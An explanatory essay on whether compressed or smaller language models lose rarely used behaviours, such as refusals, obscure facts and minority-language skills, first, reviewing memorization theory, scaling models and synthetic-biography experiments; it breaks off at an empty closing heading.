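# Do AI models lose rarely used behaviours first when their capacity is reduced?

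## Rare behaviour, model capacity and what it means to be lost first

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its knowledge and behaviour depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn it into an assistant. Most of its tendency to decline harmful requests comes from this phase. A model's capacity is how much it can store and compute, which depends on the number of weights and the precision of each.

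A model with 8 billion weights, at the usual 16 bits each, takes up about 15 gigabytes, too much for most phones. People therefore compress trained models so that they need less memory or computation to run, then check the results with average scores on standard tests. The averages often look fine, but behaviours that were rare in training, or that users seldom call on, may be lost before the abilities that the averages measure.

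Kadadekar (2026) reports in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, a small chat model, kept its score for text quality when stored in 4 bits per weight, but its rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 21 percentage points. The quality score was BERTScore, which measures how closely a model's text matches a reference answer. Most users never see a model refuse anything, so this looks like a rare behaviour being lost first, but we can't tell from one case whether rarity had anything to do with it.

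Two claims are also easy to confuse here, though either could be true without the other. The first is that a model trained with less capacity never stores rare items. The second is that compressing a finished model erases rare items first.

### Ways to make a model smaller

Pruning removes weights from a trained model. The share of weights removed is called sparsity. At 50% sparsity, the simplest kind of pruning would turn the weights 0.9, −0.02, 0.4 and 0.01 into 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0, on the assumption that the weights closest to zero contributed little. This is unstructured pruning, which removes weights individually. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers, and the result is easier to speed up on standard hardware, according to the survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026). Unstructured pruning can save less space than expected.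 When von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) zeroed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in *UNICOMP*, a comparison of seven compression techniques, the file stayed at 14.96 gigabytes, because a zero takes as much room as any other number in an ordinary file.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores each one in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, but four bits only 16. If those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, weights of 0.234 and 0.187 both become 0.2. Each rounding error is small, but there are billions of them. In the same comparison, 4-bit quantization cut Llama 3.1 8B from 14.96 to 5.40 gigabytes.

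Many pruning and quantization methods run sample text through the model to find out which weights matter. This text is called calibration data, and it is unrelated to model calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. At least in pruning, what a model loses depends partly on the choice of sample. Llama 3.1 8B solved 77% of the school maths problems in a standard test before pruning, 37% after pruning with general web text as the sample, and 55% after pruning with maths and science questions. Von Rad and colleagues found no significant gain in reasoning from the same change of sample in quantized models.

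Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the teacher gives three candidates for the next word probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the student learns to reproduce those probabilities, whereas ordinary text would show it only the word that came next. The student is usually smaller. The Minitron models in the comparison, for example, have about 4 billion weights, and their teacher has 8 billion. A student that is too small has difficulty approximating its teacher, according to *Towards Understanding Best Practices for Quantization of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

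The simplest way to reduce a model's capacity is to train one with fewer parameters. Von Rad and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes. On the same kind of school maths problems, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 41%, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 88%. The smaller model never learned to solve the problems it fails, so it didn't lose that ability through having something removed.

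Pruning and quantization alter the weights of a model that has already learned a behaviour, so a researcher can put the same questions to both versions and see which answers changed. Distillation and small-scale training limit how much a model can learn in the first place. Suppose the training text contains a million facts and a model has room for 600,000. Which 400,000 it leaves out depends on how learning works. If someone instead takes a model that holds all million and rounds its weights, which facts fail depends on how the model stores them. Knowing which facts a small model fails to learn therefore doesn't tell us which facts a larger model would lose when its weights are rounded.

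In practice, methods can combine damage to a trained model with training under limited capacity. The Minitron students start as pruned copies of their teacher and are then retrained at the smaller size. Developers can also apply quantization during training, which lets the model adapt to the rounding, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that this can substantially reduce the loss of accuracy. But for models that people run on their own machines, quantizing after training is the default, according to Kadadekar.

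### What "rare" can mean

"Rare" usually means infrequent in the pretraining data. Web text roughly follows a power law, in which a few items occur very often and most occur hardly at all. If frequency were exactly proportional to one over rank, and the most common fact appeared a million times, the thousandth most common would appear a thousand times and the hundred-thousandth only ten. The frequent items are called the head and the many infrequent ones the long tail. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) put obscure entities, specialist knowledge and minority languages in the tail. They also say that low frequency is necessary but not sufficient for an item to belong there, because the way in which it is rare also matters.

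A behaviour can also be rare in post-training data, which is a far smaller collection with a different mix. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the open model of the same name, reports 104,869 prompts for training its reasoning model with reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good answers: 30,186 each for maths and for following precise instructions, 23,110 for coding and 21,387 for general chat. There is no safety category. Examples of refusing can still enter at an earlier stage, but the lack of a category suggests how small their share can be. One of the main sources of chat prompts was also restricted to English.

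A behaviour can also be rare in the sense that it is seldom called on in use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025. Claude strongly resisted the user, which includes refusing outright, in 3.0% of them. The sample left out conversations that were mainly about facts, so the share across all traffic could differ.

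Finally, people sometimes say "rare" when they mean hard or atypical. A photograph of a dog from a strange angle belongs to a very common class, but a classifier may still get it wrong. Requests that a model should refuse also vary in difficulty. Beam, an open-weight language model, refuses or redirects 94.7% of clearly harmful requests but 83.4% of harmful ones with an ambiguous or innocent-looking framing, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Difficulty can also matter when a skill is not obviously rare in training. Pruning half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B left it with 84% of its original accuracy on knowledge tests but 40% on reasoning tests, although much of the reasoning score comes from maths, which is not neglected in post-training.

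The behaviours that people worry about rank differently on these scales. The entries below are rough judgements, and some would differ between developers.

| Behaviour | In pretraining data | In post-training data | In use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | People decline things in ordinary text, but seldom as an AI assistant | Present, often as a small share | Rare | Low for blatant requests, higher for ambiguous ones |
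| Obscure facts | Rare | Rare | Each fact rare, the whole class common | Little reasoning needed, but hard to work out if forgotten |
| Minority-language skills | Rare | Usually rare | Rare overall, constant for speakers | High |
| Calibrated doubt | Constant as a probability, less common in words | Depends on the rewards | Relevant to nearly every answer | High, above all on rare topics |

Minority languages come closest to being rare in every sense. They are also harder for models because, as Badhe and colleagues explain, the software that cuts text into tokens favours English and breaks words of less common languages into long strings of fragments.

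Calibrated doubt is an unusual case. Pretraining penalises a model for bad probabilities at every token, so in one sense no behaviour gets more practice. But saying "I'm not sure" is a separate behaviour, and training doesn't always reward it. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a correct maths answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so admitting ignorance scores no better than a wrong guess. Badhe and colleagues report that models asked about rare topics often give fluent but wrong answers when they should express doubt, though their paper also describes post-training that pushes models to hedge on obscure questions.

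"Rare behaviours go first" therefore covers several hypotheses, and evidence for one may offer little support for another. If quantized models lose refusals early, that is no evidence that frequency in pretraining matters. Rarity in use is a particularly implausible direct cause, because a model's weights don't degrade when they go unused and a quantization method has no record of what users ask. Usage could still matter indirectly if the calibration data resemble everyday requests and so never trigger the behaviour, or if testers copy everyday requests and so never notice that the behaviour is gone.

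### What "first" can mean

Suppose compression reduces a model's accuracy from 60% to 48% on questions about well-known facts and from 10% to 7% on questions about obscure ones. Which kind of fact it lost first depends on how loss is measured. Accuracy fell by more percentage points on the well-known facts (12 against 3), but the model lost a larger share of its original accuracy on the obscure ones (30% against 20%).

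The head lost more percentage points, falling 12 points from 60% to 48%, while the tail fell 3 points from 10% to 7%. But the tail did worse on retention, which is the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's. It kept 70% of its original accuracy, and the head kept 80%. Both calculations are correct, but the tail started at 10%, so it could not have lost 12 points.

This kind of disagreement is easy to produce. Call the original accuracies *H* for the head and *T* for the tail, and let *h* and *t* be the fractions of them that compression removes. The tail has the lower retention when *t* is greater than *h*. The head loses more points when *hH* is greater than *tT*. Both hold whenever

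1 < *t*/*h* < *H*/*T*.

In the example, *t*/*h* is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and *H*/*T* is 6. The tail could lose nearly six times as large a fraction of its accuracy as the head and still lose fewer points.

In real models too, which group loses more can depend on how the loss is measured. Von Rad and colleagues tested one of the Minitron students on multiple-choice questions in widely used and less-resourced languages. Compared with the original Llama model, accuracy fell from 60.28% to 46.80% in the widely used group and from 47.45% to 35.25% in the less-resourced one. The widely used languages lost slightly more points (13.5 against 12.2), but the less-resourced ones kept a smaller share of their original accuracy (74% against 78%). These figures are not corrected for lucky guesses.

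A third way to define "first" is to compress step by step and note the level at which a set drop appears. Here is the invented example again, with an intermediate step added:

| Group | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 60% | 57% | 48% |
| Tail | 10% | 8.5% | 7% |

If the set drop is 5 points, the head crosses the line at 3 bits and the tail hasn't crossed it at all. If the set drop is a tenth of the original accuracy, the tail crosses at 4 bits and the head only at 3. This measure seems closest to the ordinary meaning of "first", but the result depends on the cutoff as well as on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of the original accuracy. Kadadekar tested a series of formats from roughly 8 bits per weight down to 2. The largest change in any model's refusal rate, as scored by another language model, stayed under 3 points down to 4 bits, then reached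 8 points at 3 bits and 16 at 2. The first serious change therefore comes at 3 bits with a 5-point cutoff, but at 2 bits with a 10-point cutoff.

Retention is usually the fairest of these measures for testing whether compression affects rare items disproportionately, because it accounts for the tail's low starting score. It is also the noisiest. On a test of 100 obscure questions, a fall from 10% to 7% is a difference of three questions, and the sampling error on the original score alone is about 3 points. An overall average is steadier but barely reflects losses in the tail. If nine questions in ten concern well-known facts, a model could lose every obscure fact it had and its total score would fall only from 55% to 54%.

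Retention can also mislead when a behaviour starts near 100%, as refusals of blatantly harmful requests tend to. A model whose refusal rate on such requests falls from 99% to 97% has lost 2 percentage points and kept 98% of the behaviour, but it now complies with three times as many of them.

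## Why long-tail theories expect rare items to go first

There are two theoretical reasons to expect rare items to go first. One is Feldman's argument about memorization, and the other is a theory of how skills accumulate as networks grow. Neural networks that classify images or text often get 95–100% of their training examples right but only 50–80% of new ones. A gap that wide means they have memorized many training labels, including those of odd or mislabelled examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that this memorization is useful if the data have a long tail.

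### Memorizing examples that appear once

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photos labelled "bird" cover many species, shown in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these combinations account for most of the photos, and many others are rare. In a training set of *n* examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once, and these lone examples are called singletons. If a singleton's label can't be inferred from the rest of the data, a learner can only get it right by memorizing it.

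An example's memorization score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on all the data, minus the probability that it does so after training on everything except that example. If a photo of a heron in flight gets the right label in 95% of training runs that include it and 30% of runs that don't, its score is 0.65.

A singleton may come from a subpopulation that makes up roughly 1/*n* of all data. Other members of it will then turn up in use, and the memorized label will help with them. Or it may come from a subpopulation so rare that the model will practically never meet it again. A learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so if it skips singletons to avoid the useless ones, it misses the useful ones too. In a long-tailed distribution, subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n* make up a substantial part of the data between them, and the misses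 add up. Feldman's bound puts a number on this:

error ≥ best achievable error + *τ*₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

The cost per singleton, *τ*₁, is the average true frequency of items that turned up exactly once:

*τ*₁ = E[*α*²(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[*α*(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here *α* is an item's true frequency and E is an average over the frequencies the item might have. An item of frequency *α* appears exactly once in *n* draws with probability *nα*(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the ratio is an average of *α* weighted by that probability.

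In one of Feldman's examples, a learner sees 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible items, whose frequencies are proportional to one over their rank. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons, and *τ*₁ is 0.47/50,000. If there are ten equally common classes and the model guesses on singletons, it gets about 7,650 of them wrong. At *τ*₁ each, these mistakes add about 7 percentage points to the best possible learner's 15% error.

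The result depends on the shape of the tail. If no items had frequencies near 1/*n*, nearly all singletons would be outliers, and a learner could ignore them while losing almost no accuracy. The simple version also treats a subpopulation as one item that repeats exactly, whereas photos in the same subpopulation differ. To cover realistic data, Feldman assumes that getting one member of a subpopulation right makes a model more likely to get the others right. He proves this for some simple classifiers and expects it to hold for deep networks.

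### A learner that cannot memorize everything

The full theorem also covers mistakes on items that appear more than once. In the example above, the formula adds 0.47/*n* to the error for a mistake on an item that appeared once, about 1.1/*n* for one that appeared twice and about 9/*n* for one that appeared ten times. If every item takes up the same room and there isn't enough room for all of them, dropping items that appeared once adds the least error. But the theorem doesn't show that a real learner does this. A learner that memorized those items and forgot the common ones would also satisfy the bound, with a much higher error.

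Feldman gets closer to a prediction by considering learners that can't raise any example's memorization score above some cap. This cap hardly affects common items. If an item appears 20 times, deleting one copy leaves 19, so each copy's score is near zero even though the model always gets the item right. Because of how the score works, the cap mainly affects rare items.

The added error also falls unevenly on groups. Feldman imagines a dataset with 50,000 examples from one group and 10,000 from another, each group containing 5,000 subpopulations. With no cap, the best achievable error is 1.8% for the larger group and 11.3% for the smaller. A cap of 0.5 adds about 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. The smaller group therefore loses more percentage points and keeps a smaller share of its accuracy (96% against 98%).

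Feldman lists compression among the techniques that impose a cap of this kind, and cites later experiments on compressed image classifiers as confirmation. But he describes the mechanism, "somewhat simplistically" in his words, as a trade-off in which a learner uses capacity on an odd example only if doing so improves training accuracy enough to justify it. That fits training with a penalty on model size, but rounding the weights of a finished model involves no such trade-off between examples.

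### Tests of Feldman's theory

Some of the supporting evidence comes from differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any single example can affect the model, which is close to the cap in the theory. Feldman cites an experiment in which private training reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training, and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8%. In related work, most of the examples that ordinary models got right and private models got wrong were atypical or outliers.

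Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on image datasets. They found many pairs of similar-looking, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image sharply reduced accuracy on the test image without affecting accuracy on other test images. The theory predicts this for singletons from subpopulations that are rare but not negligible.

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) ran similar tests on text, using a small language model and three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They estimated memorization scores mathematically because retraining the model without each example would have been too slow. Among negative reviews, 36% of phrases in the most memorized tenth were positive, compared with 23% in all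 negative reviews and 15% in the least memorized tenth. One of the most memorized reviews praises a film's premise at length before criticizing the script harshly. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples reduced accuracy more than removing examples at random.

These results support the claim that memorizing unusual examples helps with new ones. They are weaker evidence about capacity, since the two studies that removed examples changed the training data but not the model's size. A mixed review is also atypical, which isn't quite the same as infrequent. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticize earlier work for blurring such distinctions. They separate rare classes, valid but atypical examples, and noise such as wrong labels. The difference matters for compression because forgetting a wrong label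 loses nothing useful, while forgetting a valid rare item might hurt performance on more than that item. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare items also help a model handle new combinations of them.

### Skills learned in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to explain why average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) falls smoothly along a power law as networks grow, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. They propose that a network learns many separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Each unit is either learned or not, networks learn the most useful ones first, and how often each is useful follows a power law. The "quantization" in the title refers to these units, not to storing weights in fewer bits.

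The power law for loss follows in a few lines. Number the units from most to least used, and suppose unit *k* is needed for a share *p*ₖ of all predictions, where

*p*ₖ = *k*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃ⁾ / *Z*

and *Z* is whatever constant makes the shares add up to 1. Assume that each prediction needs exactly one unit, and that its loss is *v* if the model has the unit and a higher value, *u*, if it doesn't. A model with the first *n* units then has an average loss of

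*v*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) + *u*(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …) = *v* + (*u* − *v*)(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …)

Even a model with every unit would have loss *v*, so the second term is the excess. When *n* is large, the sum of *k*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃ⁾ over the missing units is close to the area under the same curve from *n* to infinity, which is *n*⁻ᵃ/*a*. Therefore

excess loss ≈ (*u* − *v*) × *n*⁻ᵃ / (*aZ*)

If *a* = 0.5, the excess loss is proportional to 1/√*n*. Cutting the model from 10,000 units to 2,500 raises 1/√*n* from 1/100 to 1/50, which doubles the excess loss. All of the increase comes from losing units 2,501 to 10,000, the rarer ones. Although the model has lost three quarters of its units, the share of predictions that need a missing unit rises only from 0.77% to 1.53%. Losing just the tenth most used unit would do more damage than losing those 7,500, because 1.2% of predictions depend on it.

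Michaud and colleagues assume that each unit takes up the same number of parameters, *C*, so a network with *N* parameters has room for about *N*/*C* units and its excess loss is proportional to *N*⁻ᵃ. If some units need more parameters than others, filling the network becomes a knapsack problem, and the order depends on each unit's benefit per parameter rather than on frequency alone.

A network may also lack a rare unit because it saw too few examples. In the case above, unit 10,000 comes up once in about 2.6 million predictions, so if learning it took 100 examples, the training set would need about 260 million predictions. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the limits on parameters and data in a single law, and points out that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills. When data are the limit, a larger model would lack the rare skill too.

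### Tests on toy data and language models

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset in which their assumptions held. It had 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly from the most to the least frequent. Each subtask had a rough size threshold, below which networks failed it and above which they solved it, but average performance across all 500 improved smoothly with size.

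However, the exponent for network size differed somewhat from the predicted value, and results were noisier when network size varied than when the amount of data did. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting weights may affect which subtasks it learns. If so, frequency sets the order only approximately, even in a dataset built to suit the theory.

The language experiments used Pythia, a set of models trained on the same text, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers). Loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083, for the six smallest models, but the largest didn't fit the trend. An exponent that low implies a very heavy tail. Cutting the number of units to a quarter would raise the excess loss by only 12%, whereas it doubled with the exponent of 0.5 in the example above.

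Michaud and colleagues then looked for the units. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which the model seemed to rely on the same weights. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, group sizes should fall with rank along a power law with a slope of about −1.08. They measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. This is weak support, because a wide range of slopes would have been consistent with the theory. On the toy data, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method found about −1.1.

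Prediction of most tokens also improved gradually, over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most predictions use many units, but they concede that treating learning as smooth may be simpler. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the theory treats skills as independent, although some may build on others, and that the groups it finds often don't correspond to skills people can interpret.

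Other researchers have used the theory anyway. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on an open language model, uses it to explain why a design that can express more kinds of computation might also learn more efficiently, but doesn't test it. The power law also has rival explanations. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to interference between features, which overlap because a network has to represent many more of them than its width can keep separate. On this account, loss can fall smoothly with size even if smaller models aren't missing any particular skill, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that they lack rare skills.

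Direct evidence requires controlling how often a task appears. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted invented tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and another was a form of addition. The tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch (the text a model processes in one training step) to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. These models also did well on pairs of tokens they hadn't seen in training, so they had learned the rule and not just the examples.

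Their theory, which they prove for a simplified network, ranks features by utility instead of frequency. Utility is a task's frequency multiplied by the strength of the feature that the network would learn for it. A feature with strength 8 from a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.08, so it ranks above a feature with strength 1 from a task that makes up 4%, which has a utility of 0.04. A small model can therefore keep a rare feature and drop a more common one. Across many tasks of similar difficulty, though, it tends to drop the rare ones.

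Huang and colleagues also found that a small model does start to learn a rare task when it appears, but updates from common tasks overwrite that learning before the task appears again. Models learned the task less well when the same total number of examples came in larger bunches with longer gaps between them. In their simplified networks, the small versions could have represented any one of the tasks, but training up to ten times longer didn't help because the rare tasks kept losing out to the common ones throughout training.

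### Limited learning and later damage

That competition is over by the time anyone compresses a finished model. Rounding the model's weights involves no updates from common tasks, so if rare skills do fail first under compression, something other than the process Huang and colleagues observed must explain it.

The *N*/*C* formula describes a network that filled its space through training, with the most useful units going in first. It doesn't follow that pruning three quarters of the weights removes the rarest three quarters of the units, because pruning takes weights from wherever they happen to be. If every unit sat in its own block of 1,000 weights and pruning deleted half of all weights at random, the most used unit would lose about as many weights as the least used. Quantization doesn't change *N* at all, so the formula, taken literally, predicts that it removes no units.

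Feldman's bound covers compressed models because it holds for any procedure that turns training data into a classifier, including training a large network and then rounding it. If the rounded model gets singletons wrong, its error rises by at least the amount given in the theorem. The theorem does not establish whether rounding affects singletons more than other examples.

Both theories could predict that rare items go first if we also assumed that a model learns rare items less securely, so that the right answer beats the alternatives by a smaller margin. Suppose rounding shifts the difference between the top two answers by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. An item with a margin of 4 would then fail about once in 30,000 cases, and an item with a margin of 1.5 about once in 15. If common items tend to have margins like 4 and rare items margins like 1.5, the rare ones will go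 first. But both theories treat an item as either learned or not, so they don't predict margins. Margins also don't have to follow frequency. A model may memorize an odd example with a wide margin after seeing it many times in training, while a common choice between two near-synonyms stays close.

Dependence between skills could also produce the pattern. If a rare skill builds on five common ones, and damage to any of them breaks it, the rare skill will fail more often than each of the five, however securely the model learned it. Rare skills would then fail because they are complex, and rarity would be only a rough guide to complexity.

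Finally, most of what a model loses can be rare even when compression ignores frequency. If compression knocks out ten units at random from the earlier model with 10,000 units and *a* = 0.5, there is about a 99% chance that the eleven most used units, each of which serves more than 1% of predictions, all survive. The average score will usually barely change, and nearly everything the model loses will be rare because most units are rare. Common and rare units are equally likely to survive in this case, so a list of rare things that a compressed model got wrong can't show that rarity made them fragile.

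## Invented biographies with controlled repetition

To find out whether rarity itself makes facts easier to lose, researchers need rare and common facts that are otherwise alike. Real facts usually differ in other ways too, and it is hard to count how often one appears in a web-sized training set. Some researchers therefore train models on biographies of invented people, giving each person random details and choosing how often each biography appears.

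### Counting what a model has stored

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million such people. Each has a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. The sentences stating these details come in random order, and each detail has 50 possible wordings, so a model can't rely on memorizing one fixed paragraph.

Because the details are random, it is possible to work out exactly how much information they contain. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and picking one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits. For one person the total is

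log₂(67,200 dates × 200 cities × 300 universities × 100 majors × 263 employers × 2 pronouns) ≈ 47.6 bits

The credit a model gets for a detail depends on *q*, the probability it gives to the right answer:

bits stored = log₂(*n* × *q*)

For a birth city, a model that guesses evenly among the 200 options has *q* = 1/200 and scores 0 bits. One that is certain of the right city scores 7.6, and one that gives it a probability of a half scores 6.6. A model therefore gets some credit for partial recall, such as knowing the birth year but not the day, as *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) points out in reusing the measure. A model that is confident of the wrong city can score below zero. The bits stored per parameter are the total for every person, plus a few more bits for each name, divided by the number of parameters.

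Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each person's details appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the details of about four million people. After training on questions about half the people, the models could use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half, though the models closest to capacity did somewhat worse at this than at completing the original sentences.

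With only 100 repetitions, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Some differences between designs also appeared only at this level. Models built like Llama matched GPT-2 at 1,000 repetitions, but at 100 repetitions GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much.

The second result shows that models store less when trained briefly, but not what happens to a rare fact that has to compete with common ones. Everyone in those training runs appeared 100 times, so nobody was rarer than anybody else, and the runs were also a tenth as long. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the result as showing how models store rare knowledge, which is a bit generous.

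The figure of 2 bits per parameter also varies between studies. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, measured on random data so that there are no patterns to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 for models that memorize random labels. In all three estimates, storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

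### Biographies mixed into web text

Real training sets contain much more than facts about people. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the mixing ratio, the biographies' share of all training tokens. They counted a detail as memorized only if the model produced it exactly.

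One set of runs used a 70-million-parameter model, 320,000 invented people and 32 billion tokens of text. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.4%.

| Biographies' share of training tokens | Details recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

When biographies made up 20% of the training text, the model learned nothing measurable about anyone in them. Gu and colleagues then trained it for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li needed only a third as many repetitions to fill their models, so the biographies' share of the training text matters far more than the number of repetitions.

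The model was also large enough to hold the biographies, but web text took up the capacity they needed. About 50 million of the model's parameters only convert tokens to and from numbers. At 2 bits each, the remaining 19 million would hold about 38 million bits, and the biographies contain fewer than 20 million.

Model size also had a threshold. At a fixed mixing ratio, small models memorized almost none of the biographies, but accuracy rose above 60% once models passed a certain size. That size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the training data. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people had near-zero accuracy up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%.

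Gu and colleagues' oddest result was that a model recalled more when its training text covered fewer people. With biographies at 20% of the text, the 410-million-parameter model recalled 0.4% of details about 1.28 million people. When they kept only 720,000 of those people and held the share at 20%, each person appeared more often and accuracy rose to 39.8%. With 800,000 people, each appeared only 10% less often than with 720,000, but accuracy was 1.2%.

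Most of these were single training runs because of the cost, but three repeats of the runs in the table gave the same pattern. Gu and colleagues found thresholds not only for facts but also for calculating the slope of a line and picking the largest of 30 numbers. In the second task, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 of the 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so it must have learned a procedure. A behaviour such as refusing could in principle have a similar threshold, but Gu and colleagues didn't test one.

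### Capacity as a knapsack

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds with the fractional knapsack problem. Someone has a bag that holds a fixed weight and several heaps of goods, such as spices, and can take any part of a heap. It is best to take all of the heap that is worth the most per kilogram, then move on to the next. For a language model, the bag is its capacity in bits, and the value of a heap is how much it reduces the average prediction loss.

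Consider a fact that accounts for a share *f* of all training predictions. If the model stores one more bit about the fact, it saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, or *f* bits per prediction on average. This value stays the same until the model has stored the whole fact. Web text has diminishing returns. If a model has already spent *M* bits on it, the loss on web text is roughly

*C* + *A* × *M*⁻ᵃ

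where *C*, *A* and *a* are constants. The next bit spent on web text therefore saves about *aA* × *M*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃ⁾. A small model still has valuable things to learn from web text, so it spends everything there. As models get larger, the value of another bit of web text falls until it drops below *f*, and from that size on the facts are worth storing. If they all have the same frequency, they become worth storing at the same moment, which is why the change is so abrupt.

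The theory also gives the lowest frequency at which a model of a given size will learn a fact:

threshold frequency ∝ *M*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃ⁾

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law, and made biographies 1% of the training text. For each model size, they recorded the frequency below which accuracy fell under 80%. They estimated *a* at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so this threshold should be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152, which is fairly close. With that exponent, halving a model's size multiplies the threshold by about 2.2. The smaller model would fail to learn facts with frequencies between the old and new thresholds, but would still learn more common ones.

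This is good evidence that models trained with less capacity leave out rare facts first, because the same model was trained on people who appeared often and people who appeared rarely, and the two groups differed only in frequency. It also fits the theory that networks learn discrete units, starting with the most used. But frequency alone determines the order here only because the biographies are all alike, and items that differ in size or usefulness can rank differently. In the example below, all the numbers are invented, and storing a fact takes more bits than it saves because the model also has to recognize the name.

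| Item | Uses per token | Loss saved per use (bits) | Bits to store | Value per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular fact | 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 30 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Grammar rule | 10⁻² | 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Refusal rule | 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 10³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Obscure fact | 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The value per bit is the uses per token times the loss saved per use, divided by the bits needed. The refusal rule is used 100 times less often than the grammar rule but is worth half as much per bit, because it saves more loss per use and needs a tenth as many bits. A model would store the popular fact first, even though it is used a thousand times less often than the grammar rule. A model with room for 10,500 bits would store the popular fact, the grammar rule and 47% of the refusal rule, but not the obscure fact.

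Rarity alone therefore doesn't determine the order in which things are lost. If the refusal rule needed only 400 bits, its value per bit would be 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ and it would rank above the grammar rule. But among facts of similar size, differences in frequency can be large enough to outweigh everything else, as they do for the obscure fact here. Nobody has measured these quantities for refusals. Since models learn most refusals in post-training, the relevant frequencies and savings would have to come from that stage. It also isn't obvious what it would mean to store 47% of a rule.

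Models also store less in actual training than the theory assumes. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training text "junk", meaning biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely to be worth learning. An ideal learner would have ignored the junk, but the models stored up to 20 times less about the useful people, who still appeared 100 times each. When the useful people appeared 1,000 times each, the models stored only 1.3 times less about them, so the junk seems mainly to have slowed learning. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography cut the reduction at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. How much a model stores about a rare topic can therefore depend on how easy that topic is to distinguish from the junk around it during training.

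### Rounding the weights afterwards

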